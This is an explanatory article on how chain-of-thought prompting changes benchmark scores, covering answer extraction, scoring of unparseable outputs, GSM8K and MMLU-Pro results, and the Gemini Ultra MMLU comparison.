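# Chain-of-thought prompting as an evaluation protocol: when it changes benchmark scores, and what it costs in output length and answer parsing

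## How a chain-of-thought evaluation is run

In a chain-of-thought evaluation, the evaluator asks a language model to write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before it answers each question in a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known correct answers. The alternative is to ask for the answer directly, with no written reasoning. The choice changes the score by twenty points or more on some benchmarks and hardly at all on others. It also changes how much text the model produces and how hard it is to find the answer in that text.

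Models read and write in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and developers charge by the token. The prompt is the text the model receives, made up of the question and any instructions the evaluator adds. Given a prompt, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Under greedy decoding, the evaluator's software appends the most probable token to the text and repeats the process until the model produces an end marker or the output reaches the token limit, which the evaluator sets in advance. An output that reaches the limit is truncated, or cut off, often before the final answer.

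Greedy decoding always picks the likeliest next token, so it gives nearly the same output every time. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) used it for all 14 models it tested. The alternative is to sample the next token at random according to its probability, with a temperature setting that controls how far the choices stray from the likeliest tokens. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks model performance, samples when it runs GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It used a temperature of 1.0 for Claude models and 0.7 for Llama models.

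A zero-shot prompt contains only the instructions and the question, while a few-shot prompt also includes a few solved questions before the real one. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) used five examples per subject for its multiple-choice benchmark. The examples include worked reasoning in a CoT run and answers without reasoning in a direct run. Both kinds show the model how to format its answer, which helps a program find it later. Sprague and colleagues found that adding examples made little difference to which tasks benefit from CoT.

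### One question, two prompts

In an invented word problem, a library has 18 shelves with 24 books on each, and it lends out 150 books. How many remain? The solution takes two steps, 18 × 24 = 432 and 432 − 150 = 282, and a benchmark would store 282 as the reference answer.

To get a direct answer, the evaluator adds an instruction to the prompt. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) uses "Give only the final answer, without any working". If the model replies "292", its answer is wrong and only a token or two long. The model had to do both steps before it wrote the first digit.

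For the CoT run, the evaluator replaces that instruction with "Let's think step by step". The output might then be, "18 shelves with 24 books each hold 18 × 24 = 432 books. The library lends out 150, so 432 − 150 = 282 remain. The answer is 282." This takes about forty or fifty tokens. The model generates each token from all the tokens before it, so it can use the 432 already in the text when it subtracts.

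An extraction rule then finds the final answer in both outputs. For example, it might search for "the answer is" followed by a number and, if the phrase is missing, take the last number in the output. This rule extracts 292 from the direct output and 282 from the chain of thought. The reference answer is 282, so the direct answer scores 0 and the chain-of-thought answer scores 1. Each method's accuracy on the benchmark is its average score over all questions.

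Small changes in the reply can make this rule extract the wrong number. If the model had closed with "So 282 books remain on the 18 shelves", the rule would have found no key phrase and taken the last number, 18, and a correct solution would have scored zero. If the token limit had fallen just after "lends out 150", the rule would have returned 150. A stricter rule, without the last-number fallback, would have returned nothing in either case, and both outputs would have counted as unparseable. The fallback extracts a number from more replies, but some of those numbers were not presented as answers.

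*In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) describes a rule for extracting answers on GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems. The rule tries four patterns in order: a number after four hash signs, a number inside a typeset box, the phrase "the answer is N", and finally the last standalone number. It left fewer than 0.1% of outputs unparseable. The last-number fallback almost guarantees such a low rate, since nearly every attempt at a word problem contains some number, so the rate does not show whether the rule picked the right one.

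In Sprague and colleagues' notation, the evaluator wraps a question q in a prompt I(q), draws an output y from the model's distribution p(y | I(q)), and returns extract(y). Only I changes between the two protocols in this notation, but in practice extract must also locate the answer within a chain of thought. Sprague and colleagues tailored extract to each model and dataset to keep unparseable outputs rare.

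### Three ways to score an item

Many benchmark scores involve no generated text at all. In option-probability scoring, which works for multiple-choice questions, the evaluator appends each option to the prompt in turn and looks up how probable the model finds it. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, set out the calculation as their widely used software, the LM Evaluation Harness, performs it. For an option y made of tokens y₁ to yₘ after a prompt x,

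log P(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

and the option with the highest total counts as the model's answer.

Summing the log-probabilities of an option's tokens penalises long options. An option of three tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a total probability of 0.125 and scores below a one-token option with probability 0.2. Dividing each option's total log-probability by its number of tokens reverses the ranking (−0.69 per token against −1.61), and evaluators differ on whether to do this.

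Evaluations also differ in what they score. Some show the question alone and score the full text of each option, while others list the options with letters and score only the letter. Biderman and colleagues ran GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model from 2022, both ways on ARC-Easy, a set of mostly four-option science questions. It scored 72.4% on the option texts and 26.5% on the letters, which is about the same as random guessing. They interpreted its outputs as showing that the model failed to follow the lettered format.

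The method is useful for measuring direct answers, though, because it guarantees that no chain of thought comes before the answer and removes the need for extraction, according to *In Case You Missed It* (2024). It also works on base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method is more common for evaluating models during pretraining, while comparing generated text with the reference is standard for models that have had further training.

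Many companies that sell their models through an online interface do not reveal the probabilities the models assign to answer options. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a recent benchmark of higher mathematics with three options per question, therefore uses option probabilities to score models with downloadable weights and generated text to score closed models. A gap between the two groups combines differences between the models with differences in scoring method.

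In the second kind of scoring, the model generates a short answer, like the "292" above, and a program compares it with the reference. This works through any interface and for questions without answer options. The model may still write out its reasoning even when asked for only the answer, unless the evaluator writes the opening of the reply and cuts the reply short.

After the model writes its chain of thought, the evaluator has to extract the final answer. This is difficult because the same answer can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognising that two phrasings mean the same thing are the models under test. Biderman and colleagues call this the Key Problem. Evaluators therefore try to fix the answer's format in advance. Epoch AI's zero-shot prompt for GPQA Diamond tells the model to think step by step and finish with a line of the form "ANSWER: $LETTER", where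 $LETTER is the letter of the chosen option. Wang and colleagues set the format through their instructions and five examples. Their program looks for "answer is" followed by a letter from A to J, then tries a second pattern built on "Answer:", and if both fail it picks an option at random.

Option-probability scoring does not work unchanged in a CoT run. It scores the options at one fixed place, directly after the question and a cue such as "Answer:", which is where the reasoning begins in a CoT run. Scoring there would measure a direct answer, even if the prompt included "think step by step", because the model would not yet have written any reasoning. The evaluator needs the probability of each option given both the question and the reasoning, so the model must generate the reasoning first. That reasoning differs from one output to the next and ends at no fixed position.

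Evaluators can still compare the probabilities of the answer options if they call the model a second time. In *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025), Jo, Lee and colleagues let the model finish its reasoning, then prompt it again with the original question, the complete first output and the cue "Answer:". The answer now has a fixed place, right after the cue, where the options' probabilities can be compared. The first zero-shot CoT experiments, in 2022, also used a second prompt to extract the answer. The second call adds another long prompt for every question. Jo and colleagues also acknowledge that the regenerated answer sometimes differs from the one the model stated in its reasoning, so this method doesn't always recover the original answer.

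### From outputs to a reported gain

Comparisons are usually summarized by the CoT gain, which is accuracy with chain of thought minus accuracy with direct answers, in percentage points, for the same model on the same questions. A model that goes from 50% to 60% has a gain of 10 points, even though it gets 20% more questions right. Sprague and colleagues call this the CoT delta. Using sampling instead of greedy decoding seems to change the gain little, at least in the one check that Ariel and colleagues made. When they sampled at a temperature of 0.7, the gains of five models on a set of competition mathematics problems moved by less than a point.

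Unparseable outputs matter more. Let e be the share of outputs from which the rule extracts an answer, a the accuracy among those, and g the average credit that the evaluator gives to the rest. The reported score is

S = e·a + (1 − e)·g

Suppose the extraction rule finds an answer in 92% of chain-of-thought (CoT) outputs, and 60% of those answers are correct. If the evaluator counts the remaining outputs as wrong, the CoT score is 0.92 × 0.60 = 55.2%. Direct answers are short and easy to parse, so suppose the rule finds an answer in 99% of them and 50% of those are correct, which gives a score of 0.99 × 0.50 = 49.5%. The reported gain from CoT is then 5.7 percentage points, although its accuracy on extracted answers is 10 points higher.

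The unread 8% of outputs lower the CoT score by 4.8 points, while the direct score drops by only half a point, so the measured gain is 4.3 points too small. At e = 0.825, the CoT score would fall to 49.5%, the same as the direct score. A benchmark table would then show no benefit from reasoning, even though the model scores ten points higher with CoT when its answers can be read.

Evaluators use different values of g. Jo and colleagues mark an output as incorrect if the rule finds no answer, so g = 0. The random pick in MMLU-Pro gives a g slightly above 0.1, because 17% of its questions have fewer than ten options. With g = 0.1, the CoT score in the example rises to 56.0%. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) excludes unparseable outputs from the calculation, so the score is a, which is the same as setting g equal to a.

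| Treatment of unparseable outputs | CoT score (e = 0.92, a = 0.60) | Direct score (e = 0.99, a = 0.50) | CoT gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong (g = 0) | 55.2% | 49.5% | 5.7 points |
| Random guess among ten options (g = 0.1) | 56.0% | 49.6% | 6.4 points |
| Leave out (g = a) | 60.0% | 50.0% | 10.0 points |

The fairest row depends on why the rule failed. If the model solved the problem but wrote the result in an unexpected format, a zero penalizes the formatting, and 10 points better reflects its reasoning. If the output can't be parsed because the model repeated itself until it hit the token limit, there is no answer to credit.

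Excluding outputs that could not be read assumes that the model would have done as well on those questions as on the others. That looks too generous for truncated outputs. Jo and colleagues examined outputs from five reasoning models that were cut off at 4,096 tokens, before the model had finished thinking. Even under the extraction rule that suited each model best, only 26% to 42% of these outputs were correct, compared with 65% to 84% for the same models over the whole benchmark. Part of that gap again comes from failed extraction, but the questions that produce long outputs are probably also harder.

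Evaluators usually publish only S. Two evaluators can get identical outputs from the same model on the same questions and still report different gains if their extraction code differs. Biderman and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to release both the extraction code and the raw outputs, because without them readers cannot tell whether a model answered incorrectly or only failed to follow the required format.

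Models with a reasoning mode now write a chain of thought without being asked. Some, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, reject requests to turn it off, according to OpenAI's documentation and Anthropic's *Thinking* page. The reasoning counts toward the token limit, so an evaluator who sets the limit too low can pay for thousands of tokens and receive no visible answer.

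## GSM8K, 2022: the first large gains on school mathematics

Before models had a reasoning mode, evaluators had to prompt for a chain of thought, and they measured the first large gains from doing so on GSM8K. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) introduced the benchmark, which has about 8,500 word problems, 1,319 of them in the test set and the rest for training. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and its answer is a single number. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. The solution is 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, 8 × 12 = 96 cookies, and 96 ÷ 16 = 6 cookies each.

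Contractors wrote the GSM8K problems and solved them in ordinary sentences. Other contractors then solved each problem again, and the team repaired or discarded any problem where the answers disagreed. In a final check on a smaller sample, contractors still disagreed on 1.7% of the problems, which Cobbe and colleagues take as the share that are faulty or ambiguous.

This design happens to suit a comparison between direct answers and chains of thought. A program can check both against the same stored number, and a model can rarely guess that number, whereas it would guess correctly on a quarter of four-option questions. The arithmetic is easy, but each step depends on the result of the previous one, as in the library problem.

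Cobbe and colleagues had already found that writing out the steps improves accuracy. They fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-3 on GSM8K's training problems. The model solved 20.6% of the test problems when trained to write out a solution first, and 5.2% when trained to output only the answer.

### Eight worked examples

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got a similar effect at Google without any further training. Their few-shot prompts contained eight solved questions. In one, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The direct prompt gives only the answer, "The answer is 11." The chain-of-thought prompt first works out that the cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11, then ends with the same sentence. Neither prompt includes an instruction about whether to reason, and the model continues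 the pattern in the examples.

The researchers wrote the eight examples themselves, did not tune them, and used the same set for four word-problem benchmarks. They ran 14 models from five families with greedy decoding. The table gives GSM8K accuracy, in percent, for ten of these models.

| Model | Parameters | Examples with answers alone | Examples with reasoning | CoT gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
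| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 | −1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7 | 8.2 | +2.5 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 | +7.8 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 | −1.6 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 | +31.3 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 | −0.8 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 | +20.3 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 | +39.0 |
| UL2 | 20 billion | 4.1 | 4.4 | +0.3 |
| Codex | not given | 19.7 | 63.1 | +43.4 |

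The previous best score on GSM8K was 55%. Cobbe and colleagues had reached it by fine-tuning the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, sampling 100 solutions per question, and having a second fine-tuned model, the verifier, pick the most promising one. PaLM, a Google model, scored slightly higher with eight examples and one output per question, although it was about three times as large. Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, scored higher than PaLM.

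Wei and colleagues also read 50 correct and 50 wrong answers from the largest LaMDA model. At most two of the correct answers came from faulty reasoning. Of the wrong answers, 46% had a chain of thought that was nearly right, with a minor error such as a miscalculation or one missing step. The other 54% contained a misreading of the problem or incoherent reasoning. When the researchers used a Python program to recompute the equations in the chains of thought, the five models they list gained only 1.7 to 3.5 points.

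### Model size and the number of steps

Wei and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought prompting hurts most models below 10 billion parameters, and their data support this. Their conclusion that it yields gains only at around 100 billion parameters is too strict, since PaLM at 62 billion tripled its score, while LaMDA at 137 billion gained less than 8 points. The gain grows with size within each model family, but the families differ too much for one threshold to fit them all. Larger models had often also received more training computation, which Wei and colleagues acknowledge as a confounder.

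"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" gives several reasons why small models failed. They were weak at arithmetic, and they made mistakes even on toy tasks that only required repeating the steps of the examples with new names. They also often repeated themselves or never reached a final answer, which left nothing to parse. Some of the loss in the top rows of the table may therefore come from unparseable output rather than worse reasoning.

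From these results, Wei and colleagues concluded that the gain is large when the task is hard and needs several steps, the model is large, and the scaling curve (accuracy plotted against model size) is relatively flat for direct answers. PaLM 540B on GSM8K meets all three conditions. Between 8 and 540 billion parameters, PaLM's accuracy rose by 13 points with direct answers and by 53 with chain-of-thought prompting.

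The gains shrink on shorter problems. Wei and colleagues split MAWPS, an older collection of word problems, into four subsets. On SingleOp, which has one-operation problems, PaLM 540B scored 94.1% with both standard and chain-of-thought prompts. Chain-of-thought prompting lowered its score from 93.9% to 91.9% on AddSub, another easy subset, but raised it from 42.2% to 94.7% on MultiArith, which has multi-step problems.

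A ceiling could explain this, because a model that already gets 94% right has little left to gain. But results from smaller models suggest that the number of steps also matters. The 68-billion-parameter LaMDA got only 36.5% of SingleOp problems right when answering directly, so it had plenty of room to improve. Reasoning raised its score by just 4.3 points there, compared with 23.7 points on MultiArith.

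### What the ablations rule out

An ablation removes or changes one part of a method to see whether the benefit depends on it. Wei and colleagues tested three rival explanations for the gain, writing a variant of the eight examples for each. These are LaMDA 137B's scores, in percent, on GSM8K and two easier sets of word problems.

| Content of the worked examples | GSM8K | ASDiv | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|---|
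| Answer alone | 6.5 | 40.1 | 43.2 |
| Reasoning, then answer | 14.3 | 46.6 | 57.9 |
| Equation only, then answer | 5.4 | 45.9 | 50.1 |
| Row of dots, then answer | 6.4 | 39.4 | 41.3 |
| Answer, then reasoning | 6.1 | 38.6 | 43.6 |

Prompting the model to write only an equation brings nearly all of the chain-of-thought gain on ASDiv, about half of it on MAWPS and none of it on GSM8K. This suggests that on GSM8K a chain of thought does more than make the model write down the equation to be solved. Wei and colleagues think that GSM8K's wording is too involved to translate into an equation in one step. In one of their examples, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a ping-pong game and 25% more in the next 20. Prompted for an equation only, LaMDA wrote (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6. With a chain of thought, it worked out 5 points for the second period and reached the correct total, 9.

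Another possibility is that any extra tokens help, because the model does more computation before it answers. The dots test this by giving each example as many dots as its equation has characters, and the scores stay at the level of direct answers. This rules out a benefit from filler of that length. It is weaker evidence about longer filler, since a full chain of thought is usually much longer than its equation.

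The examples might also help by activating relevant knowledge, regardless of what the model then writes. Placing the reasoning after the answer tests this, because the prompt still contains all the reasoning but the model has to give its answer first. The gain disappears here too, so the model needs to write the steps before the answer, as expected if it uses the intermediate results. Wei and colleagues ran the same variants on PaLM 540B and drew the same conclusions.

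The exact wording of the reasoning had a smaller effect. LaMDA 137B scored 14.3% on GSM8K with the original solutions, and 15.5% and 17.6% with solutions that two other members of the team wrote for the same eight questions. It scored 11.1% with a deliberately terse version. Its score for direct answers was 6.5%, so the gain ranged from 4.6 to 11.1 points depending on who wrote the examples and how.

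### "Let's think step by step"

A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples. They gave the model the question and began its answer with "Let's think step by step."

A prompt without examples doesn't show the model how to phrase its final answer, so Kojima and colleagues called the model twice. The first call produces the reasoning. The second prompt consists of the first prompt, the reasoning, and the words "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". The model completes the sentence, and a program takes the first number in the completion. In the library problem above, the model would continue with "282", and a later mention of the 18 shelves wouldn't affect the result. For the direct baseline, they put a similar cue, "The answer (arabic numerals) is", straight after the question.

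The main model was text-davinci-002, the GPT-3 version in the 175-billion-parameter row of the first table. Its accuracy on GSM8K was as follows.

| Prompt | Direct answer | Chain of thought | CoT gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 10.4% | 40.7% | +30.3 |
| Eight examples | 15.6% | 48.7% | +33.1 |

The five-word phrase adds 30 points to the direct score, and including the eight examples adds another 8. Most of the gain that Wei and colleagues found therefore came from getting the model to write out steps, rather than from showing it how. Without examples, PaLM 540B improved by a similar amount, from 12.5% to 43.0%.

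Small choices in the protocol can also move a score by about two points. With the shorter cue "The answer is", the direct baseline rose from 10.4% to 12.5%, and the gain fell from 30.3 to 28.0 points. Using the same model and the same eight examples, Wei and colleagues measured 46.9% and Kojima and colleagues later measured 48.7%. Both teams got 15.6% for direct answers, so the difference may lie in how they extracted answers from the longer outputs.

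Like the last-number fallback, the two-prompt method almost always returns a number, even when the model hasn't worked one out. Kojima and colleagues limited most models to 128 tokens. In one of their examples, Wendy sells all but 3 of 9 chocolate bars at $3 each. The model used up its tokens setting up an algebraic variable, before it had calculated anything. The second prompt still produced an answer of $12, but the correct answer is $18.

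Another typical error was continuing after reaching the right result. Asked how much Adam spent on a ferris wheel ride, the model correctly found 81 dollars, then subtracted this from the 117 dollars he had paid for all his tickets and answered 36. Unnecessary steps like this made up 10% of the errors Kojima and colleagues examined in zero-shot runs on MultiArith, and 2.4% in runs with worked examples, which show the model where a solution stops.

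### Other phrases, other sizes

Kojima and colleagues then tried 16 opening phrases, again with text-davinci-002 but on MultiArith rather than GSM8K. The direct baseline on MultiArith was 17.7%.

| Opening phrase | Accuracy on MultiArith |
|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step." | 78.7% |
| "First," | 77.3% |
| "Let's think about this logically." | 74.5% |
| "Let's think" | 57.5% |
| "The answer is after the proof." | 45.7% |
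| "Don't think. Just feel." | 18.8% |
| "Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer." | 18.7% |
| "Abrakadabra!" | 15.5% |
| "By using the fact that the earth is round," | 9.3% |

Phrases that encourage reasoning all beat the baseline, and misleading or irrelevant ones do not, so the gain doesn't come merely from adding text. But the gain for this model ranges from 28 points with "The answer is after the proof." to 61 with the best phrase, so an evaluator's choice of phrase can change the reported gain by up to 33 points.

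The model size at which chain of thought starts to help also depends partly on the prompt. PaLM 62B gained 20.3 points on GSM8K with Wei and colleagues' eight examples. With "Let's think step by step" and no examples, it rose only from 7.0% to 10.5%, and PaLM 8B rose from 2.1% to 2.4%.

Both teams used one output per question for the scores above. Kojima and colleagues also sampled 40 chains of thought per question from PaLM 540B and took the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. This raised the model's zero-shot score on GSM8K from 43.0% to 70.1% but required roughly forty times as much output.

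### GSM8K in 2026

These scores are now out of date. In 2026, Ariel and colleagues ran Alibaba's flagship model, Qwen4-Max, on 100 GSM8K questions with its reasoning mode off. It scored 96.3% with "Let's think step by step" and 94.9% when asked for the answer only, a gain of 1.4 points, though about three quarters of the "answer only" replies were long enough to contain some working. They did not test the flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

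Large open-weight models score about as high when they reason, but most still score much lower when they don't. With reasoning, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash went from 71% to 97% and Mistral Large 3 from 56% to 96%. If Cobbe and colleagues' estimate of faulty questions is right, the scores with reasoning are within a few points of the maximum, and GSM8K can hardly rank these models any more when they write out their steps, though it can still separate them by their scores without reasoning.

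The link between size and gain has changed the most. In 2022, PaLM with 8 billion parameters did slightly worse with a chain of thought. In Ariel and colleagues' test, the similarly sized Ministral 3 8B went from 24% to 93%, while Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion parameters, gained 41 points. Both do very well with written steps, but the large model has less to gain because it can solve many more of the problems without them. Ariel and colleagues also compared models of different sizes within eight series, each from a single developer. When the baseline was a prompt asking for the answer alone, the gain on GSM8K rose with size in only four of them.

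## MMLU and MMLU-Pro: the same format, opposite results

School word problems suit chain-of-thought prompting because each step uses the result of the one before. Many exam questions have no such steps and only require recalling a fact. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020) introduced MMLU, the best-known benchmark of exam questions. Its 15,908 questions have four options each and cover 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to world religions. Students collected them from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Five questions per subject serve as examples for few-shot prompts, 1,540 are for tuning settings, and about 14,000 make up the test.

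Developers usually reported MMLU scores using prompts with five examples and no written reasoning. Under that protocol, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in March 2023, according to the timeline in *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026). Wang and colleagues noted that nearly all the strongest models of early and mid-2024 still scored between 86% and 87%, which made them hard to rank with MMLU. They built MMLU-Pro as a harder replacement.

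### How Wang and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark

They first merged the 57 subjects into 14 disciplines and ran eight small open models, with 6 to 13 billion parameters, on 13,937 MMLU questions. They dropped a question as too easy if more than four of the eight models answered it correctly. This removed 5,886 questions, or 42%. The filter removed 60% of the business questions and 57% of the history questions, but only 16% of the mathematics questions.

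They then added problems from a science and engineering website, from TheoremQA (problems that require applying a theorem), and from SciBench (college science problems). GPT-4-Turbo wrote three wrong options for each problem that came without answer options, then six more for every question, old and new, to bring the total to ten.

Experts checked the result in two rounds. In the first, they removed questions with wrong answers, missing information or an unsuitable format. In the second, Gemini 1.5 Pro flagged options marked wrong that might be right, and the experts deleted those that were. They found 1,953 such options in the MMLU questions alone, and the deletions left some questions with fewer than ten options. The finished benchmark has 12,032 questions, 57% of them from MMLU.

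One worked example in the MMLU-Pro prompt is to find the magnification of a telescope whose lenses are 100 cm apart and whose eyepiece has a focal length of 20 cm. The other lens must have a focal length of 80 cm, so the magnification is 80 ÷ 20 = 4. The ten options include 5, which is the result of skipping the subtraction and dividing 100 by 20. Another example is about where most short-period comets come from. The reasoning in the prompt does little more than state that they come from the Kuiper belt, so writing out the reasoning doesn't help a model that doesn't know this.

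Wang and colleagues ran five models with both protocols on both benchmarks. The table gives accuracy in percent and gains in points.

| Model | MMLU, direct | MMLU, CoT | CoT gain | MMLU-Pro, direct | MMLU-Pro, CoT | CoT gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.2 | 88.7 | +1.5 | 53.5 | 72.6 | +19.1 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 86.7 | 86.5 | −0.2 | 48.4 | 63.7 | +15.3 |
| Phi-3-medium | 78.0 | 79.4 | +1.4 | 47.5 | 55.7 | +8.2 |
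| Llama-3-8B | 66.6 | 62.7 | −3.9 | 31.5 | 35.4 | +3.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 66.0 | 62.4 | −3.6 | 27.0 | 33.7 | +6.7 |

Chain of thought helps all five models more on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU. Wang and colleagues overstate the MMLU result when they write that chain of thought hurts performance, since two of the five models improved slightly. When they tried 24 reasonable prompts, MMLU scores typically varied by 4 to 5 points, so any of the MMLU gains in the table could come from the wording of the prompt. On MMLU-Pro, the prompts changed scores by about 2 points and never by more than 3.74. All five MMLU-Pro gains are larger than 3.74 points, though Llama-3-8B's is only slightly larger.

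GPT-4o's 1.5-point gain on MMLU is especially uncertain. The 88.7% in the table matches the published score in *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, but Wang and colleagues report 87.4% elsewhere in their paper. With that figure, the gain would be 0.2 points.

### What the redesign can account for

Wang and colleagues take the larger gains as evidence that MMLU-Pro has more questions that need complex reasoning. The table alone can't establish this, because they changed the options, difficulty and sources together and compared only overall scores. Some arithmetic with GPT-4o's scores does narrow the possible explanations.

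A ceiling effect may explain part of the difference. GPT-4o got only 12.8% of MMLU questions wrong when it answered directly, so it could not have gained 19 points there, as it did on MMLU-Pro. But chain of thought also cut its error rate by only 12% on MMLU, compared with 41% on MMLU-Pro, so the ceiling isn't the full explanation. Llama-3-8B got a third of MMLU questions wrong when it answered directly, and its score still fell with chain of thought.

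The number of options also matters a little. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses on the rest. With n options its score is

S = k + (1 − k)/n

If reasoning raises k by 10 points, the score rises by 7.5 points with four options and by 9 points with ten, which is 1.2 times as much.

The filter has a similar effect. If chain of thought changed nothing on the 42% of questions that Wang and colleagues dropped, all of GPT-4o's gain on MMLU came from the other 58%, where it would be 1.7 times as large. Multiplying the 1.5-point MMLU gain by 1.7 and by the earlier factor of 1.2 gives about 3 points, far short of the 19.1-point gain on MMLU-Pro.

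The rest must come from the new questions or from the new wrong options. If the surviving MMLU questions gained only 3 points, the new questions would have to gain about 40 for the average to reach 19.1. Gains that large occur on calculations, as on GSM8K, and about three fifths of the new questions are in mathematics, physics, chemistry or engineering. The others are in subjects such as biology, business and psychology, where a 40-point gain seems too large. So the added options probably also made the old questions harder to answer directly. The guessing formula ignores this effect because it assumes that plausible wrong options lower accuracy only when the model is guessing.

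Based on these numbers, I think the explanation is partly right because MMLU-Pro contains many more problems that need working out. But I think its gain also reflects the removal of easy questions and wrong options that are closer to the right answer.

An evaluator could separate these causes by running both protocols on the 6,810 MMLU questions kept in MMLU-Pro, once with their original four options and once with ten.

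Gemma-7B's row has a separate problem, because Gemma-7B was one of the eight filter models. The filter tended to remove questions that Gemma-7B had answered correctly, including lucky guesses. If the eight models answered directly during filtering, the filtering lowered Gemma-7B's direct score more than its chain-of-thought score and inflated its gain.

### Gemini Ultra and the 32 chains

The choice of protocol on MMLU had already caused a public dispute. In December 2023 Google announced Gemini Ultra, then its largest model, with an MMLU score of 90.0%. In *Introducing Gemini*, Pichai and Hassabis called it the first model to outperform human experts, whose accuracy MMLU's creators had put at 89.8%. Google's product page compared the 90.0% with 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4, with a footnote that the prompting techniques differed.

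For GPT-4's MMLU score, the prompt contained five examples and the model gave one direct answer per question. For Gemini Ultra's, Google used a procedure that the technical report, *Gemini* (2023), calls uncertainty-routed chain of thought. The model wrote 32 chains of thought for each question. If the share that reached the most common answer exceeded a threshold, Google used that answer; otherwise, it used the model's direct answer. Google tuned the threshold for each model on MMLU's validation questions.

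With a threshold of 60%, if 24 of the 32 chains end in B, agreement is 75% and the answer is B. If 14 end in B, 10 in C and 8 in D, agreement is 44%, so the direct answer is used, even if it is A.

The technical report also gives scores for both models under the same protocols, in percent.

| Protocol | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five examples, direct answer | 83.7 | 86.4 (OpenAI's figure) |
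| Greedy direct answer, Google's comparison | 84.0 | 84.2 |
| Majority of 32 chains | 85.0 | about 87.3 |
| 32 chains with routing | 90.0 | 87.3 |

Gemini Ultra leads in only one row, by nearly 3 points with routing. With five examples and a direct answer, it trails by 2.7 points. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz pointed this out at the time.

Routing is still a sensible method. It gave Gemini Ultra 5 points more than the majority vote and 6 more than direct answers, which is possible only if the chains and the direct answers fail on different questions. It gave GPT-4 no gain over the majority vote. Routing requires 32 chains and a direct answer per question, so another model's score is comparable only if it comes from a similar amount of computation.

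Microsoft's *Steering at the Frontier* describes such an effort for GPT-4 using Medprompt, a method that combines several calls to the model. Five calls per question gave 89.1% and twenty gave 89.56%. An extended version that also used simple prompts and the model's confidence in each candidate answer reached 90.10%, against Gemini Ultra's 90.04%. The difference is about eight questions out of 14,000, which is smaller than the sampling error of about a quarter of a point on a test of that size. The two scores are therefore a tie, and neither is clearly above the human figure of 89.8%.

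### Voting on recall and on calculation

Self-consistency takes the most common answer from several chains, without routing. It is less obvious why this should help on MMLU than on word problems, since a second chain can't supply a fact the model doesn't know. Hoshino, Honda and Zhang (2026), in *Does Self-Consistency Improve the Recall of Encyclopedic Knowledge?*, tested it by splitting MMLU's subjects into 18 that involve symbolic reasoning, such as physics and accounting, and 39 that mostly test recall, such as law and history. They sorted the subjects by whether equals signs appear in the questions, a cue they adapted from Sprague and colleagues' analysis.

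GPT-4o received no examples. The program reads an answer from the last line of each chain of thought, discards chains without a valid answer, and breaks ties alphabetically. Accuracies are in percent.

| Protocol | All of MMLU | Symbolic subjects | Recall subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 83.3 | 75.5 | 85.6 |
| One chain of thought | 87.9 | 90.4 | 87.1 |
| Vote over 5 chains | 88.6 | 91.3 | 87.9 |
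| Vote over 20 chains | 88.9 | 91.9 | 88.0 |

A single chain of thought adds 14.9 points on the symbolic subjects and 1.6 on the recall subjects. Judging from the averages, the symbolic subjects contain a little under a quarter of the questions but account for about three quarters of the overall gain. Voting over 20 chains adds another 1.6 points on the symbolic subjects and 0.9 on the recall subjects, and both increases are statistically significant.

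Voting helps with recall because the model doesn't always give the same answer. Hoshino and colleagues show two chains for a question about when a situation analysis takes place in programme planning. Both give plausible reasons but reach different answers. If the model reaches the right answer in 60% of its chains and one particular wrong answer in the rest, a majority of five independent chains is right 68% of the time. If only 40% of its chains are right, the majority is right 32% of the time. Voting makes the model's most common answer more likely to be the final one, so it raises accuracy on questions where that answer is right and lowers it where that answer is wrong.

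Agreement among chains is also a usable signal of confidence, and Google's routing relies on it. Across the test, the share of chains that gave the winning answer had a correlation of 0.42 with whether that answer was correct.

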